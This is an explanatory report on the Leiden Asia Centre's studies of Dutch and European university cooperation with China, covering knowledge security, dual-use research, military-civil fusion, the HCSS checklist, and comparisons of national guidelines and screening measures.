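# Leiden Asia Centre reports on Dutch and European research cooperation with China

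## The centre and its first reports, 2017 to 2019

The Leiden Asia Centre is an independent research centre affiliated with Leiden University in the Netherlands. A gift from the Vaes Elias Fund made the centre possible, and its researchers work with a wide range of Dutch partners, according to d'Hooghe and Lammertink (2019), in *Hoger onderwijs- en onderzoekssamenwerking tussen Nederland en China*. Between 2017 and 2022 the centre published five studies of higher education and research ties with China. The studies examine how European universities can keep the substantial benefits of these ties without handing over knowledge that the Chinese side may put to unwelcome uses.

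Much of the worry is about dual-use technology, meaning knowledge or equipment with both civilian and military (or repressive) uses. The Berlin institute MERICS, in *Recalibrating the EU's research and innovation engagement with China*, gives the example of research on drugs to prevent brain damage at high altitude. Such a drug could help mountaineers as well as Chinese soldiers on the Tibetan plateau, and the research took place in a laboratory of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. China's policy of military-civil fusion links civilian and military science so that research serves both the economy and the armed forces. The Dutch use the term "knowledge security" for protecting research against unwanted transfer, foreign interference and unethical use; the usual term in the EU and the OECD is "research security".

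The centre's project page, *Strengthening Europe-China Collaboration in Higher Education and Research*, lists the five studies:

- 2017: *Dutch higher education and Chinese students in the Netherlands*, by Tianmu Hong, Frank Pieke, Laurens Steehouder and Ju Lin van Veldhuizen
- 2018: *Assessing Europe-China Collaboration in Higher Education and Research*, by Ingrid d'Hooghe, Annemarie Montulet, Marijn de Wolff and Frank Pieke
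- 2019: a short update in Dutch, by d'Hooghe and Jonas Lammertink
- 2020: *Towards Sustainable Europe-China Collaboration in Higher Education and Research*, by d'Hooghe and Lammertink
- 2022: *How National Governments and Research Institutions Safeguard Knowledge Development in Science and Technology*, by d'Hooghe and Lammertink

The first study, by Hong and colleagues, traced the growth of Chinese enrolment in Dutch higher education from fewer than 200 in 2000 to 4,638 bachelor's and master's students in 2014. Leiden Asia Centre's *The Effect of the Influx of Chinese Students and Knowledge Workers* records that the study's partners included the Chinese embassy and the China Scholarship Council (CSC), the Chinese government body that pays for students and PhD researchers to go abroad.

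### The 2018 assessment

By early 2018 the centre's researchers had shifted their focus from students to strategy. Leiden Asia Centre's project plan, *Europe and China*, pointed to signs that Beijing was bringing the foreign contacts of Chinese institutions and individuals into one coordinated approach. The researchers wanted to know what that approach aimed to achieve, how well it worked and where it coincided with European interests. They thought that shutting China out and letting things take their course were both responses based on preconceptions. Half of the project dealt with Chinese investment in Europe. The other half dealt with research, innovation and academic freedom, and became the 2018 assessment.

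For the fieldwork, the centre worked with The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank. They held more than 40 interviews with scientists and university staff, in the Netherlands and abroad, who had worked with China. According to HCSS's *Checklist for Collaboration with Chinese Universities and Other Research Institutions*, they also did research in Poland, Germany and Denmark and spoke to Chinese researchers. They made further inquiries with Brainport Eindhoven, the technology cluster in the south of the Netherlands, and with the Dutch security services. Interviews are a reasonable way to learn how participants experience cooperation but a weaker way to learn how often it goes badly wrong, since people who already work with China may not notice a theft or may not want to report one.

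The main conclusion, as d'Hooghe and Lammertink restated it a year later, was that European institutions benefit from cooperation but mostly know too little about its risks. Those risks were unequal partnerships, encroachment on academic freedom, weak data management and espionage, loss of intellectual property, and political influence. Chinese partners had a strategy and often set the agenda. On the European side, the report found no clear strategy and little knowledge of China or of the institutions that Europeans were signing agreements with.

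Mare (2018), Leiden University's newspaper, covered the presentation in The Hague that November. The researchers listed China's attractions as millions of students, plenty of data, good facilities, looser privacy law and, above all, money. Research that looser privacy law makes easier in China may be hard to defend before an ethics committee at home. Pieke also described security officers who meet returning research students and ask what they did abroad and what the rest of their research group is doing. He knew of one student who escaped this by moving from hotel to hotel, and another who pretended to know nothing. He offered these only as anecdotes, but they explain why he thought universities should brief such students before they go home.

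Mare also reported a Dutch example of poor preparation. The University of Groningen was well advanced with plans for a branch campus in Yantai, China, when it learned, to its complete surprise, that a senior Communist Party official would head the campus. D'Hooghe considered this normal in China, where universities are not independent of the party-state, and thought foreign partners had to plan for it.

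The report therefore recommended that Europe continue cooperating, "beyond naivety", with national or EU protocols to limit the risks and more cooperation within Europe. It also recommended sending more European students to China and continuing to attract Chinese talent. Each institution was to have a long-term strategy based on a clear agenda of its own, a proper assessment of the risks, thorough knowledge of its partners and the Chinese system, and resources comparable to those of the Chinese side. Providing comparable resources is the expensive part. "Who pays, decides," d'Hooghe told her audience, and a member of Groningen's Yantai team agreed that a country that contributes no money of its own is vulnerable.

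### Should exclusion be taboo?

The 2018 report stated that it "should no longer be taboo" to consider targeted measures on national security grounds, such as keeping "certain foreign nationals" out of "specific study programmes" or research projects. This sentence drew more attention than all of the above. National security here included the protection of critical infrastructure.

Times Higher Education ran the story on 12 November 2018. The online headline kept the word "taboo", and Havergal (2018), *Barring Chinese from research projects 'should not be taboo'*, quoted the sentence in full. The print headline was "Bar Chinese nationals from tech research". The authors had asked governments to be willing to consider a measure, but the print headline was worded as a call to adopt it. It also changed "certain" nationals to all Chinese nationals and "specific" programmes to technology as a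 whole. Naming China was fair, though, since the report was about Europe and China and clearly had that country in view.

Pieke told Havergal that universities in Sweden, the UK, France and other countries had let technology pass to China. He would not say that there was a "genuine systematic attempt" to strip Europe of military technology, only that Europeans had been too open. The timing helped his argument, because about a week earlier the Australian Strategic Policy Institute had published a report on joint research between foreign universities and PLA scientists. Times Higher Education's *Western universities urged to rethink Chinese military ties* (2018) treated that report as the start of a wider debate.

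The obvious objection to a rule based on nationality is that it discriminates by passport, although the danger depends on what a person works on and whom they work for. In the Times Higher Education opinion piece *Nationality should not be a factor in international student admissions*, a contributor who had struggled with German visas described students who thought of changing their research field to avoid security restrictions, and doubted that such restrictions do much to hold back the countries they target. In HRK's *Leitfragen zur Hochschulkooperation mit der VR China* (2020), German university rectors made it a duty of universities to protect people from generalisation, prejudice and discrimination. D’Hooghe and Lammertink themselves noted in 2019 that Chinese students in the United States were increasingly facing discrimination as the trade war increased hostility to China.

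Pieke's remarks at the launch offer a partial answer. He asked for "a balance between naivety and paranoia" and did not want the matter presented as a clash of civilisations. This describes an attitude but does not settle who may be turned away or on what evidence.

European case law is more useful here. Sahar Fahimian, an Iranian with a master's degree from Sharif University of Technology, had won a grant for doctoral work on information security in Darmstadt, but Germany refused her entry. The EU had sanctioned Sharif for supporting the Iranian military, as Courthouse News' *Security Fears May Derail Iranian's Plan for EU Study* reported. The EU's Court of Justice held that a state may refuse a study visa to someone who poses even a potential threat to public security, and that national authorities have wide discretion in judging the threat. But the refusal must have "a sufficiently solid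 factual basis", according to the ruling as quoted by the American Society of International Law. In Fahimian's case, Germany could point to a sanctioned university and a sensitive subject, a much stronger basis than her nationality alone would have been.

In 2019, d’Hooghe and Lammertink wrote that there was no legal basis for keeping students or scientists out of Dutch universities on nationality alone. The Netherlands did, however, already screen people by field of study. Under the sanctions rules on North Korea, students and researchers of every nationality had to apply for an exemption before entering certain fields relevant to weapons proliferation, and the state could refuse anyone who posed a risk. For Iran, the authorities checked people working in fields relevant to ballistic missiles for possible links with the Iranian programme. Screening by field answers much of the objection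 about discrimination, because everyone in the field faces the same test, although officials may still examine some applicants more closely than others. It also fits the phrase "specific study programmes" better than "certain foreign nationals".

The idea of considering country of origin persisted. In 2019, a Dutch minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that a planned scheme would look at both fields and countries of origin. Danish universities later chose to screen science applicants from China, Iran and Russia, as Research Professional News' *Danish universities to conduct background checks on certain foreign applicants* reports. When d'Hooghe and Lammertink listed the 2018 recommendations in their update, they included the call for protocols but not exclusion.

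### The HCSS checklist

The joint fieldwork had a second product, written for people who have to decide about a particular partnership. Bekkers, Oosterveld and Verhagen, in *Checklist for Collaboration with Chinese Universities and Other Research Institutions*, turned the interviews into ten questions with explanatory notes. HCSS produced it for the Dutch ministries of foreign affairs and defence, and the foreign ministry had it translated into English to share with partners abroad. In short form, a university should ask:

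1. Why work with a Chinese partner and not one from another country?
2. What does each side want out of it?
3. What form will the partnership take, and who might join later?
4. Who pays, and what rights and duties follow from that?
5. Can all partners use and publish the results?
6. Do staff understand the risks and know the precautions?
7. Will there be restrictions on academic freedom?
8. Is the handling of data up to standard?
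9. Could anyone involved run political risks?
10. Are commercial interests at stake?

Bekkers and colleagues give no scores and set no threshold at which a university should refuse to cooperate. They say they do not mean to discourage cooperation, and they assume the Chinese partner has already considered similar questions itself.

The notes under each question best show what the interviewers heard. A Dutch university's representatives in China received an "urgent request" to change the subject of a mock trial for law students, and someone had glued together textbook pages containing information that China considers sensitive. Interviewees reported Communist Party cells among Chinese students at certain universities in Denmark and the Netherlands. One Chinese researcher at a Dutch university clashed with a censor, heard that returning home would end their academic career, and left for the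 United States.

The notes are hard to reconcile with the launch of the 2018 report, where money was the main attraction of cooperation. Bekkers and colleagues found it unclear how far cooperation gives access to Chinese funds. Europeans often named funding as a motive, but some interviewees said that China pays for nothing directly in Europe and that in many joint programmes each side funds its own part and no money changes hands. Where Chinese money did come in, the partner could make claims in return. One wanted 51 per cent of the intellectual property from a project with a Dutch university. Both accounts may be true, but of different universities, so an institution that expects Chinese funding should find out early which one applies to it.

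The joint study found no actual case of "data poaching" and no tangible evidence that commercially valuable knowledge from a Dutch academic partnership had reached China by improper means. There was pressure to share information, and one Dutch university made its Chinese students sign non-disclosure agreements to prevent patents from leaking. By contrast, the Dutch General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD) wrote in its annual report of April 2019, which d'Hooghe and Lammertink cite, that research findings were being stolen within legitimate partnerships. An intelligence service has access to information that academics lack, but it publishes few details that outsiders could check. The 2018 fieldwork probably documented unequal terms and censorship well, but had to rely on the intelligence services' statements about theft in the Netherlands.

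The practical advice reflects that uncertainty and is fairly easy to follow. Travellers should get a briefing before they go to China and, if possible, a debriefing afterwards, so that patterns can be spotted. They should keep the laptops and phones they use in China separate from all other equipment, and assume that the Chinese government can read whatever is on those devices. The applied research organisation TNO had gone much further and kept Chinese partners out of projects that develop new technology, while many universities had no protocol at all.

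D'Hooghe and Lammertink found that some universities put the checklist on their websites, often internal ones, while others chose not to. Leiden University refers its staff to the checklist.

### The 2019 update

d'Hooghe and Lammertink published their ten-page update in September 2019, because the politics had moved so fast in ten months. In March the European Commission had called China a "systemic rival" as well as a partner and competitor. In May the Dutch government followed with a policy paper on China. It intended to go on investing in academic cooperation but named unwanted knowledge transfer, lack of academic freedom and undue influence as problems. China meanwhile kept spending: government funding for higher education rose by 8 per cent in a year, and the education ministry announced 400 new degree programmes in fields such as artificial intelligence, robotics and big data. By the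 figures that d’Hooghe and Lammertink give, 661,100 Chinese students studied abroad in 2018, up 53,700, while 492,185 foreigners studied in China, up only about 3,000. The authors thought Europe might pick up some of the students whom the United States was putting off.

The most serious Dutch case in the update concerns Delft University of Technology. Its researchers had worked with Chinese scientists who had military connections, on models for war simulation and for the spread of gases and viruses, and on algorithms for analysing and influencing social media users. The dual use is clear, since a model of how a gas spreads through a city can help either a fire brigade or an attacker. d’Hooghe and Lammertink took the case from the Australian report and from a Dutch television programme, *Nieuwsuur*, and did not investigate it themselves. They do not say that any of the work ended up in a weapon,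 and they do not count such partnerships, Chinese PhD researchers or co-publications (papers with authors from institutions in both countries). The closest figures are in the HCSS checklist, which reports about 200 agreements between Dutch and Chinese institutions and ranks the Netherlands tenth among foreign contributors to Chinese academic publications between 2010 and 2015. Neither figure shows how much of this cooperation was in sensitive fields.

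The Delft affair exposed a gap in responsibility. The education minister held that universities were primarily responsible for vetting foreign students and researchers. Delft's vice-rector, Rob Mudde, said on television that a university can and should be vigilant, but that screening people is a task for the state, which should issue strict guidelines. Existing law did not fill the gap. EU export rules already obliged universities to apply for a licence before exporting controlled dual-use technology, but d'Hooghe and Lammertink remark in passing that they hardly ever did. This may be the most revealing remark in the update, because the same universities would have to carry out any new rules.

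University boards and China desks had become a little more alert, and a few universities now held information sessions, lent out secure phones and laptops or worked with the AIVD. Researchers often still took the risks too lightly. The report expressed some sympathy for them, because few had guidelines and it is a lot to ask someone to drop an attractive project when nobody can say how large the danger is. Talks between the foreign ministry and the universities on joint knowledge security agreements seemed to have stalled after February.

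Much of the rest of the update concerns censorship and influence. The Leiden publisher Brill broke with a Chinese partner that had removed an entire article, on satire about the Communist Party, from a journal without consulting it. A Chinese importer stopped taking 83 of the 1,466 journals that Taylor & Francis sold to Chinese libraries, all of them in the social sciences and humanities. Leiden University closed its Confucius Institute, one of the Chinese state's language and culture centres, in the summer of 2019. The institute in Groningen remained very active. Beijing was paying half the cost of the University of Groningen's chair in Chinese language and culture, and it subsidised lessons at eleven secondary schools, with textbooks that, according to the update, familiarised pupils with the Chinese view of the world and of history.

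A study published a year later only partly supported that last worry. In *China’s invloed op onderwijs in Nederland*, written for the Clingendael institute in The Hague, d’Hooghe and Dekker (2020) found no sign of political influence at the secondary schools that worked with Confucius Institutes. They did find it in higher education, mostly as self-censorship by researchers, students and university staff who deal with China. The study was small, and some interviewees did not feel free to talk.

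D'Hooghe and Lammertink thought the 2018 recommendations were as relevant as ever and added practical advice for the Netherlands. They wanted the government to talk with universities regularly about concrete problems. They also asked for checklists and protocols on single subjects such as intellectual property and data management, seminars for different audiences, a collection of good practice, and research into how to strengthen cooperation with China. Their most specific request was a China support desk for universities, where researchers could ask about a Chinese institution before signing anything. The government already ran a similar desk for companies.

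## The 2020 report on sustainable cooperation

The 2018 assessment covered the benefits and risks of working with China. *Towards Sustainable Europe-China Collaboration in Higher Education in Research* (d'Hooghe and Lammertink, October 2020) discusses what universities and governments should do about them. D'Hooghe and Lammertink seem to call cooperation "sustainable" if it is safe and mutually beneficial enough to last, though their list of definitions doesn't include the word.

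D'Hooghe and Lammertink worked mainly from academic studies, think-tank reports, and strategy papers in Chinese, English, German and Dutch. They also held 32 interviews with European scholars and with policy officers at universities, research institutes and funding agencies, all online or by telephone because of the pandemic. The interviews covered Belgium, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK, an average of four per country. The two chose these countries partly because they could get information there, and they call the result a snapshot. Two reviewers read drafts, and 33 people from Dutch universities and the Dutch government discussed the recommendations with the authors. No other country had a group discussion like this, although the advice is meant for all of Europe.

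Awareness of the risks seemed to be growing more slowly in Italy, France and Belgium than in the other five countries, although Belgium's security services used a list of Chinese universities that were off limits for certain kinds of cooperation. A Swedish interviewee described a joint project that gave the Chinese side dozens of patents and the Swedish side few or none. The Dutch government had concentrated on research universities and was only beginning to think about universities of applied sciences, whose students do internships at seaports, airports and high-tech companies. Reports of incidents were increasing everywhere, but d'Hooghe and Lammertink could not tell whether this was because China was interfering more or because Europeans were paying closer attention.

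### State plans and military-civil fusion

China wants to be a world leader in science and technology by 2049. In 2018 it spent about 242 billion euros on research and development, second only to the United States, though this was 2.1 per cent of its economy, a slightly smaller share than in the Netherlands. D'Hooghe and Lammertink describe how the state steers this money, mainly to make China self-sufficient in science and technology. The five-year plan and the industrial policy Made in China 2025 list the priority fields, including information technology, robotics, aviation and quantum computing. Ministries turn these into lists of disciplines to develop, new degree programmes and state laboratories, of which China had 501 at the end of 2018 and planned 700 by the end of 2020. In 2018 the government also placed the main research funder, the National Natural Science Foundation of China,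 under the science ministry.

A European who works with a strong Chinese laboratory is therefore quite likely to be working on something in a state plan. European governments have priority fields too, so this alone is no reason to refuse to cooperate. But it means the Chinese partner's interest may not be purely academic, and the European side should find out what that interest is.

The report covers military-civil fusion in one paragraph of the chapter on China and a few more in an appendix. d'Hooghe and Lammertink describe Chinese military organisations that recruit graduates and scholars from civilian universities, academic research that is increasingly tied to military applications, and military researchers who study abroad at the army's expense. They could read Chinese government documents on the state plans, but for military-civil fusion they depend chiefly on the Australian Strategic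 Policy Institute, whose analyst Alex Joske wrote two of the four works cited in the main paragraph. Joske is also the source of the best-known figure, that over about a decade the PLA sponsored more than 2,500 military scientists and engineers to study abroad, some of whom obscured their military ties.

The same institute launched an online tracker of Chinese universities with military or security links in 2019, and d'Hooghe and Lammertink note that it had received money from the US State Department. The funding does not make the tracker wrong, but the State Department was itself in dispute with China, and the two researchers warn elsewhere that hawks in both China and the West spin information to suit their case. D'Hooghe and Lammertink did not test the Australian figures, and they do not say how many of the 2,500 came to the eight countries they studied.

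### What the figures on cooperation cover

d'Hooghe and Lammertink measure the growth of research ties mainly by co-publications. They estimated both of their graphs from STINT's *Academic collaboration* (2018), a study by the Swedish foundation for international cooperation in research and higher education. The first graph compares Germany, Sweden and the UK from 2012 to 2017. Its scale runs from 100 to 220, so none of the three can have done much more than double its co-publications with China in those years. That is fast, although "exponentially", the word d'Hooghe and Lammertink use, suggests something more dramatic. STINT wrote of a steady increase in Sweden, to an expected 2,500 papers or more in 2017.

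The second graph shows shares by broad field. In the Swedish data, the natural sciences account for more than half of all co-publications with China, followed by engineering and technology, then medicine. The humanities produce between 7 and 15 papers a year.

STINT acknowledges that co-publications are a rough measure of cooperation. Some papers in the natural sciences have hundreds or thousands of authors from dozens of countries, and their Swedish and Chinese co-authors may never have been in contact. A paper also counts as a co-publication if one of its authors has posts in both countries. The most productive author in the Swedish data listed universities in Stockholm and Dalian on almost all of his 215 papers.

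Growth is also a weak measure of how close the ties are. STINT found that China accounted for 3.3 per cent of Sweden's international co-publications, compared with 7.1 per cent of international co-publications worldwide. Sweden therefore co-published with China only 46 per cent as much as China's worldwide share would suggest.

D'Hooghe and Lammertink cite a European Commission study which found that joint papers that name their funders acknowledge Chinese funding much more often than European funding. This is consistent with the talk of Chinese money at the 2018 launch, but it does not show that the money reached Europe, since a Chinese agency may have paid only for the Chinese half of the work.

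Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, ended automatic funding for Chinese applicants in 2014, according to the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, so China had to set up a co-funding scheme for its own participants. At the launch, Horizon 2020 Projects reported an annual budget of more than 100 million euros from the EU and about 28 million from China. d'Hooghe and Lammertink give the totals as 500 million and 130 million. Only 60 per cent of the joint projects received Chinese co-funding, and China spent less than the planned 130 million euros in total.

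Part of the explanation may be administrative. Science|Business' *EU research chief spells out the frustrations of an ‘unbalanced relationship’* reports that Brussels and Beijing handled the grants separately. A project could therefore presumably win European money and then fail to win Chinese money. Jean-Eric Paquet, the research chief of the title, complained more broadly that Chinese researchers had essentially full access to Europe, while Europeans' access in China was cumbersome and formally limited, especially in fields where China was starting to excel.

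These figures show that cooperation was large and growing, but not how much of it was dangerous, so they would not help a university decide which projects to worry about. d'Hooghe and Lammertink have no count of their own for sensitive technologies or for partners with military ties, and the Swedish data cannot supply one. The "engineering and technology" category covers bridges as well as missiles, and STINT sorted Chinese partners by institution without identifying which of them worked for the armed forces.

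### Three classes of risk

d'Hooghe and Lammertink sort the risks as follows:

- **Breaches of academic integrity:** infringements of academic freedom, low ethical standards in research, attempts at political influence, and findings put to dual use or to other uses that the researchers did not intend
- **Breaches of knowledge security:** spying, hacking, infringement of intellectual property, and any other unwanted transfer of knowledge
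- **Lack of reciprocity:** lack of transparency, unequal access to research and facilities, and broken contracts

Dual-use technology is an odd topic to find under academic integrity, but there is an argument for putting it there. If a European group publishes openly on face recognition and a police force in Xinjiang uses the method, the group has an ethical problem even though nobody has stolen anything. The appendix mentions such a case, that of a Yale professor who, according to the *New York Times*, had unknowingly contributed to the repression of Uighurs.

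The scheme causes trouble when a university divides up the work. An ethics committee usually asks about the people a study involves, such as patients or respondents. Judging whether a partner institute also works for the PLA takes someone who knows export law and Chinese institutions, and that person probably works in the security office. If dual-use goes to the ethics committee and espionage to the security office, a partner may pass both checks without anyone looking at the whole project. d'Hooghe and Lammertink depart from their own scheme in the appendix, which discusses dual-use under security, next to military ties and espionage. That seems the more useful place for it. They define academic integrity and academic freedom at the end of the report, but not knowledge security or dual-use.

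### Five sets of guidelines

Much of the report compares existing guidelines. The German rectors' questions on China and the Dutch checklist by HCSS are already familiar. The others are STINT's *Responsible internationalisation* in Sweden, *Managing Risks in Internationalisation* by the association Universities UK, and Australia's *Guidelines to Counter Foreign Interference*. The table summarizes the comparison. "Country-neutral" means that the rules apply to partners from every country without naming any.

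| Guidelines | Who drafted them | Scope | Pages | Practical detail | Who is responsible | Attention to military or repressive use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Rectors' conference, on its own initiative | China | 19 | Fairly detailed | Universities and researchers, not specified further | Considerable |
| Dutch | Think tank, for the government | China | 18 | General | Undefined | Little |
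| Swedish | STINT, on its own initiative | Country-neutral | 16 | Low; meant to start a discussion | Everyone involved | Considerable |
| British | Universities UK, at a minister's request | Country-neutral | 62 | Very detailed | Governing body and senior leadership | Considerable |
| Australian | Government and universities together | Country-neutral | 47 | Very detailed | Senior executives | Considerable |

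The last column shows that only the Dutch checklist gave little attention to the use of civilian technology for military purposes, repression or human rights violations. This is awkward for the Netherlands because a Dutch university, Delft, had provided one of the clearest examples of the problem. The checklist also came from the centre's own joint fieldwork with HCSS. d'Hooghe and Lammertink mention the gap in half a sentence and do not say how to fill it.

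D'Hooghe and Lammertink rate the British and Australian guidelines highest, because these include cases, scenarios and links to tools and make the leadership responsible. Some of the British advice is easy to put into practice right away, such as not keeping all of a project's data in one place and controlling who can enter the laboratory. One interviewee described a European university that tested this and found that outsiders could easily access its labs, computers and data. The comparison is less reliable on which guidelines cover knowledge security. They write that only the British and Dutch guidelines do, but a few lines later they praise the Australian advice on the subject.

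Of the shorter documents, only the German one has much on making cooperation better as well as safer, for instance by integrating Chinese students into university life. The Swedish one discusses "ethics dumping", in which researchers from a country with strict rules run their experiments in a country with looser ones. The Europeans are at fault in this case, and the term also fairly describes taking advantage of China's looser privacy law, which the researchers had listed as an attraction at the 2018 launch.

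Many of the people d'Hooghe and Lammertink consulted liked country-neutral rules because Russia, Iran and other countries pose risks too, and because such rules are less likely to provoke Beijing or invite complaints of discrimination. Several who had helped to write such rules said that China had been an important reason for doing so. A majority wanted general rules with a supplement on China. The German rectors had done this, and their document on China was about three times as long as the general one. This approach seems right, because a rule such as "check your partner's military ties" can be neutral, but a researcher needs to know something about China to apply it there.

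None of the guidelines compared are binding. In Australia, at least five of the eight leading research universities said they had taken measures in response. D'Hooghe and Lammertink can say only that some Dutch universities reported using the checklist.

### The dilemmas and the proposed answers

d'Hooghe and Lammertink describe several conflicts of interest that can keep a university from applying sensible guidelines. Safety conflicts with openness, since scholars increasingly share data and publications freely and dislike shielding knowledge from particular colleagues. It also conflicts with the independence of researchers, who do not want managers or ministries choosing their partners. A project's benefits, such as funding or a talented PhD researcher, arrive soon and go to a particular group, while the harm may come years later and affect the whole country. Protection also costs money,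 and the value of preventing a theft is hard to estimate.

Two interviewees also mentioned competition between universities, which people seldom discuss openly, according to the report. If one university turns down a project over integrity concerns, a less scrupulous rival may take the money and the researchers. Each university therefore has a reason to accept, even though it might prefer that they all refuse.

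d'Hooghe and Lammertink answer with three concepts: reciprocity, proportionality and trust. Openness, they argue, works only if both sides practise it, and Chinese partners are seldom fully transparent about their affiliations or about who makes the decisions. They often keep back data collected in China because the authorities class it as strategic or sensitive. A European who asks for equal access is therefore defending openness. This is a good answer to unequal terms, but it does little about dual-use. Two partners can share every file and the result can still guide a missile.

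Proportionality means that the amount of checking should match the risk, the scope and character of the project, and the nature of the partner. A group of people with different responsibilities should decide, using several sources of information. This procedure is sensible and would spare a student exchange in literature the level of checking applied to a project on drone navigation. Deciding the harder cases between those two requires some idea of how much risk is too much. d'Hooghe and Lammertink criticize the existing guidelines for containing little on this, but they do not offer a scale themselves.

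The report proposes trust as the remedy for conflicts within and between universities. It calls for open discussion, common standards of integrity and joint guidelines like those in Germany and Britain. Common standards help against competition only if a university can see that its rivals follow them. The report comes close to acknowledging this when it says that universities may have to "enforce compliance and transparency", but its final recommendations leave out enforcement.

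### The recommendations

Grouped by the people who would have to act, the advice is as follows:

- **Universities and research institutes** should learn more about Chinese institutions and their political ties, protect academic integrity and knowledge security, and look for safe new projects. They should match measures to the risk, decide who is responsible for what, and write specific guidance for each field of research.
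- **Governments** should encourage and help universities to do this, and should speak and act with one voice.
- **Governments and universities together** should consider a national coordinating body, invest in knowledge of China, and tell everyone, including Chinese partners, which criteria they use. A framework for weighing benefits against risks would help them keep measures proportionate.
- **Universities and governments in different EU countries** should cooperate more closely.

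The body of the report also proposes a "green list" of research areas in which cooperation is safe. The final recommendations omit this list and refer only to identifying opportunities.

The coordinating body is the most concrete of these ideas, and it could help small universities that cannot afford a China specialist. But the authors only ask people to "consider" it, and they propose no powers, budget or staff for it. The support desk they requested in 2019 was smaller and had a definite task, which made it easier to act on.

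The "one voice" recommendation is hard to put into practice because a science ministry may want more joint projects while an intelligence service warns against them, and the recommendation does not settle who prevails. It also does not settle who should screen foreign researchers, the question that the Delft affair had left open. Interviewees had asked for both a single voice and a clear division of tasks between government and universities, but the final list of recommendations included only the single voice.

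The weighing framework has no criteria yet. A year later, the EU R&I Knowledge Network on China set out part of the benefit side in *Quantifying and Qualifying the Benefits of R&I Cooperation with China* (2021), written under a European Commission mandate. The paper sorts benefits by who receives them: individual researchers, institutes, companies, whole research systems, or the world at large. In one of its examples, a Chinese partner has expensive equipment but lacks the knowledge to use it well, so the European partner supplies the know-how and gets to use the equipment in return. The network counts this as a benefit, but a security officer could record the same exchange as a transfer of knowledge, which shows how difficult the weighing will be.

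For the green list, d'Hooghe and Lammertink point to an existing list of safe areas for trade and investment between the EU and China, but they do not name any research field that would qualify. The priorities in the EU's 2018 roadmap for cooperation with China would be an obvious place to start, but they included aviation and biotechnology, which both have military uses. Even medicine would not be safe as a whole, since the PLA does research on altitude sickness and brain damage. A workable list would have to specify narrow topics and probably exclude certain partners, and someone would have to keep it up to date. It could still save a lot of effort, since researchers on uncontroversial subjects would know they could go ahead.

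The call for more China expertise was already further along than the report's other recommendations. Germany was paying for such expertise at universities, Sweden planned a national knowledge centre, and the Dutch government was building a network to serve ministries and universities. That network, China Kennisnetwerk, has since issued studies such as *Changing Perspectives Towards Conditions for Sustainable EU-China Academic Collaboration*. Most of the other advice depends on this expertise, because a university cannot judge what is proportionate if nobody there can find out who the partner is.

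## The 2022 comparison of nine national approaches

The five sets of guidelines in the 2020 report were all voluntary. By 2022 several governments had added laws, screening and funding conditions. The Dutch Advisory Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (AWTI), which was preparing advice to the government, wanted to know what the Netherlands could learn from them. It asked the Leiden Asia Centre how governments and research institutions elsewhere protect science and technology against risks from geopolitical change. *How National Governments and Research Institutions Safeguard Knowledge Development* (d'Hooghe and Lammertink, 2022) compares five European countries (the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Finland and the Czech Republic) with the United States, Australia, Japan and Taiwan.

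The 2022 comparison covers nine national approaches, selected after a quick scan of 13 countries. Each country needed a national approach and accessible documents and experts, and the nine were also chosen for variety in region and method. This is a sensible way to look for ideas to borrow, but every country in the sample has a national approach, so the comparison cannot show what happens when a government does nothing.

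The comparison was based mostly on desk research, along with interviews, conversations and written exchanges with 14 researchers, 15 policymakers and 5 Dutch officials posted abroad, an average of fewer than four people per country. Information was hard to get in France and the Czech Republic, and language was an obstacle in Finland, Japan and the Czech Republic.

The comparison also left out export controls, sanctions and cyber security because they apply to other sectors too. This is a large omission for dual-use technology, since export control is the main body of law governing it. AWTI's *Knowledge in conflict* (2022) explains that export control covers knowledge as well as goods but exempts fundamental research.

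### The framework and the forces behind policy

The study uses the Dutch national guidelines' definition of knowledge security and treats unwanted transfer, foreign interference and ethical problems as its three elements. In 2020 the same authors had used the term for only one of three classes of risk, alongside academic integrity and reciprocity. In the 2022 study it covers the whole subject, and reciprocity no longer has its own heading. This makes it harder to classify the problem of a partner that withholds its data.

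For each country, d'Hooghe and Lammertink listed the measures and the bodies responsible. They then asked whether the approach covered all three elements and four steps: raising awareness, identifying risks, reducing them, and identifying opportunities for safe cooperation. They also judged how practical, coherent, binding and effective the approach was, using words rather than scores.

Most of the nine countries had acted because of China and, to a lesser extent, Russia. Finnish universities had decades of experience with Russian espionage and saw no need for new measures against it, but the risks of working with China were new to them. The Czech process began with a scandal at Charles University in Prague, which closed its Czech-Chinese Centre after secret payments from the Chinese embassy came to light. The university then asked the interior ministry for help, which led to a national manual.

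Dependence on foreign money and students also makes British universities more exposed to risk, but gives them a reason not to examine the risks too closely. They received 17 per cent of their research income from abroad in 2017–2018.

### The instruments compared

The table summarizes the measures that d'Hooghe and Lammertink describe. A dash means that they mention no such measure, not that none exists.

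| Country | Rules on agreements and funding | Checks on people | Guidelines | Advice and contact with government | Lists of fields or partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Duty to notify the foreign minister or seek approval for agreements with foreign bodies that lack autonomy; register of foreign influence | – | Detailed, voluntary, country-neutral | Joint taskforce of universities and government agencies | – |
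| Czech Republic | – | – | Voluntary manual, country-neutral | Interior ministry's Centre Against Hybrid Threats | Information on sanctioned bodies |
| Finland | – | – | Short recommendations on China | Informal China roundtable with six working groups | "Traffic lights" under discussion |
| France | Government review of all international agreements | Control of access to restricted laboratories | No national guidelines found | Security officials in the ministries | Restricted zones |
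| Germany | – | – | Many, mostly from universities and research organizations | Monthly webinars; legal help with contracts | Tools for identifying sensitive fields, in development |
| Japan | Disclosure by applicants for research funds | Visa screening; voluntary checks by universities for foreign government and military ties | Checklists for researchers and institutions | Briefings and a web portal | – |
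| Taiwan | Ban on cooperation with China's parties, government and military agencies | Limits on mainland Chinese in confidential research | Manual for state-funded core research | Hotlines for students in China | Six core research fields |
| United Kingdom | Conditions set by public funders; bills on foreign money and influence before parliament | Certificate for people from certain countries in sensitive subjects | Several, detailed and well aligned | Research Collaboration Advice Team | Sensitive subjects; internal "red list" of partners, according to an interviewee |
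| United States | Disclosure by applicants for federal funds; security programmes at large recipients | Security clearance for sensitive research | From government and university associations | Web portals of funding agencies | Countries of concern |

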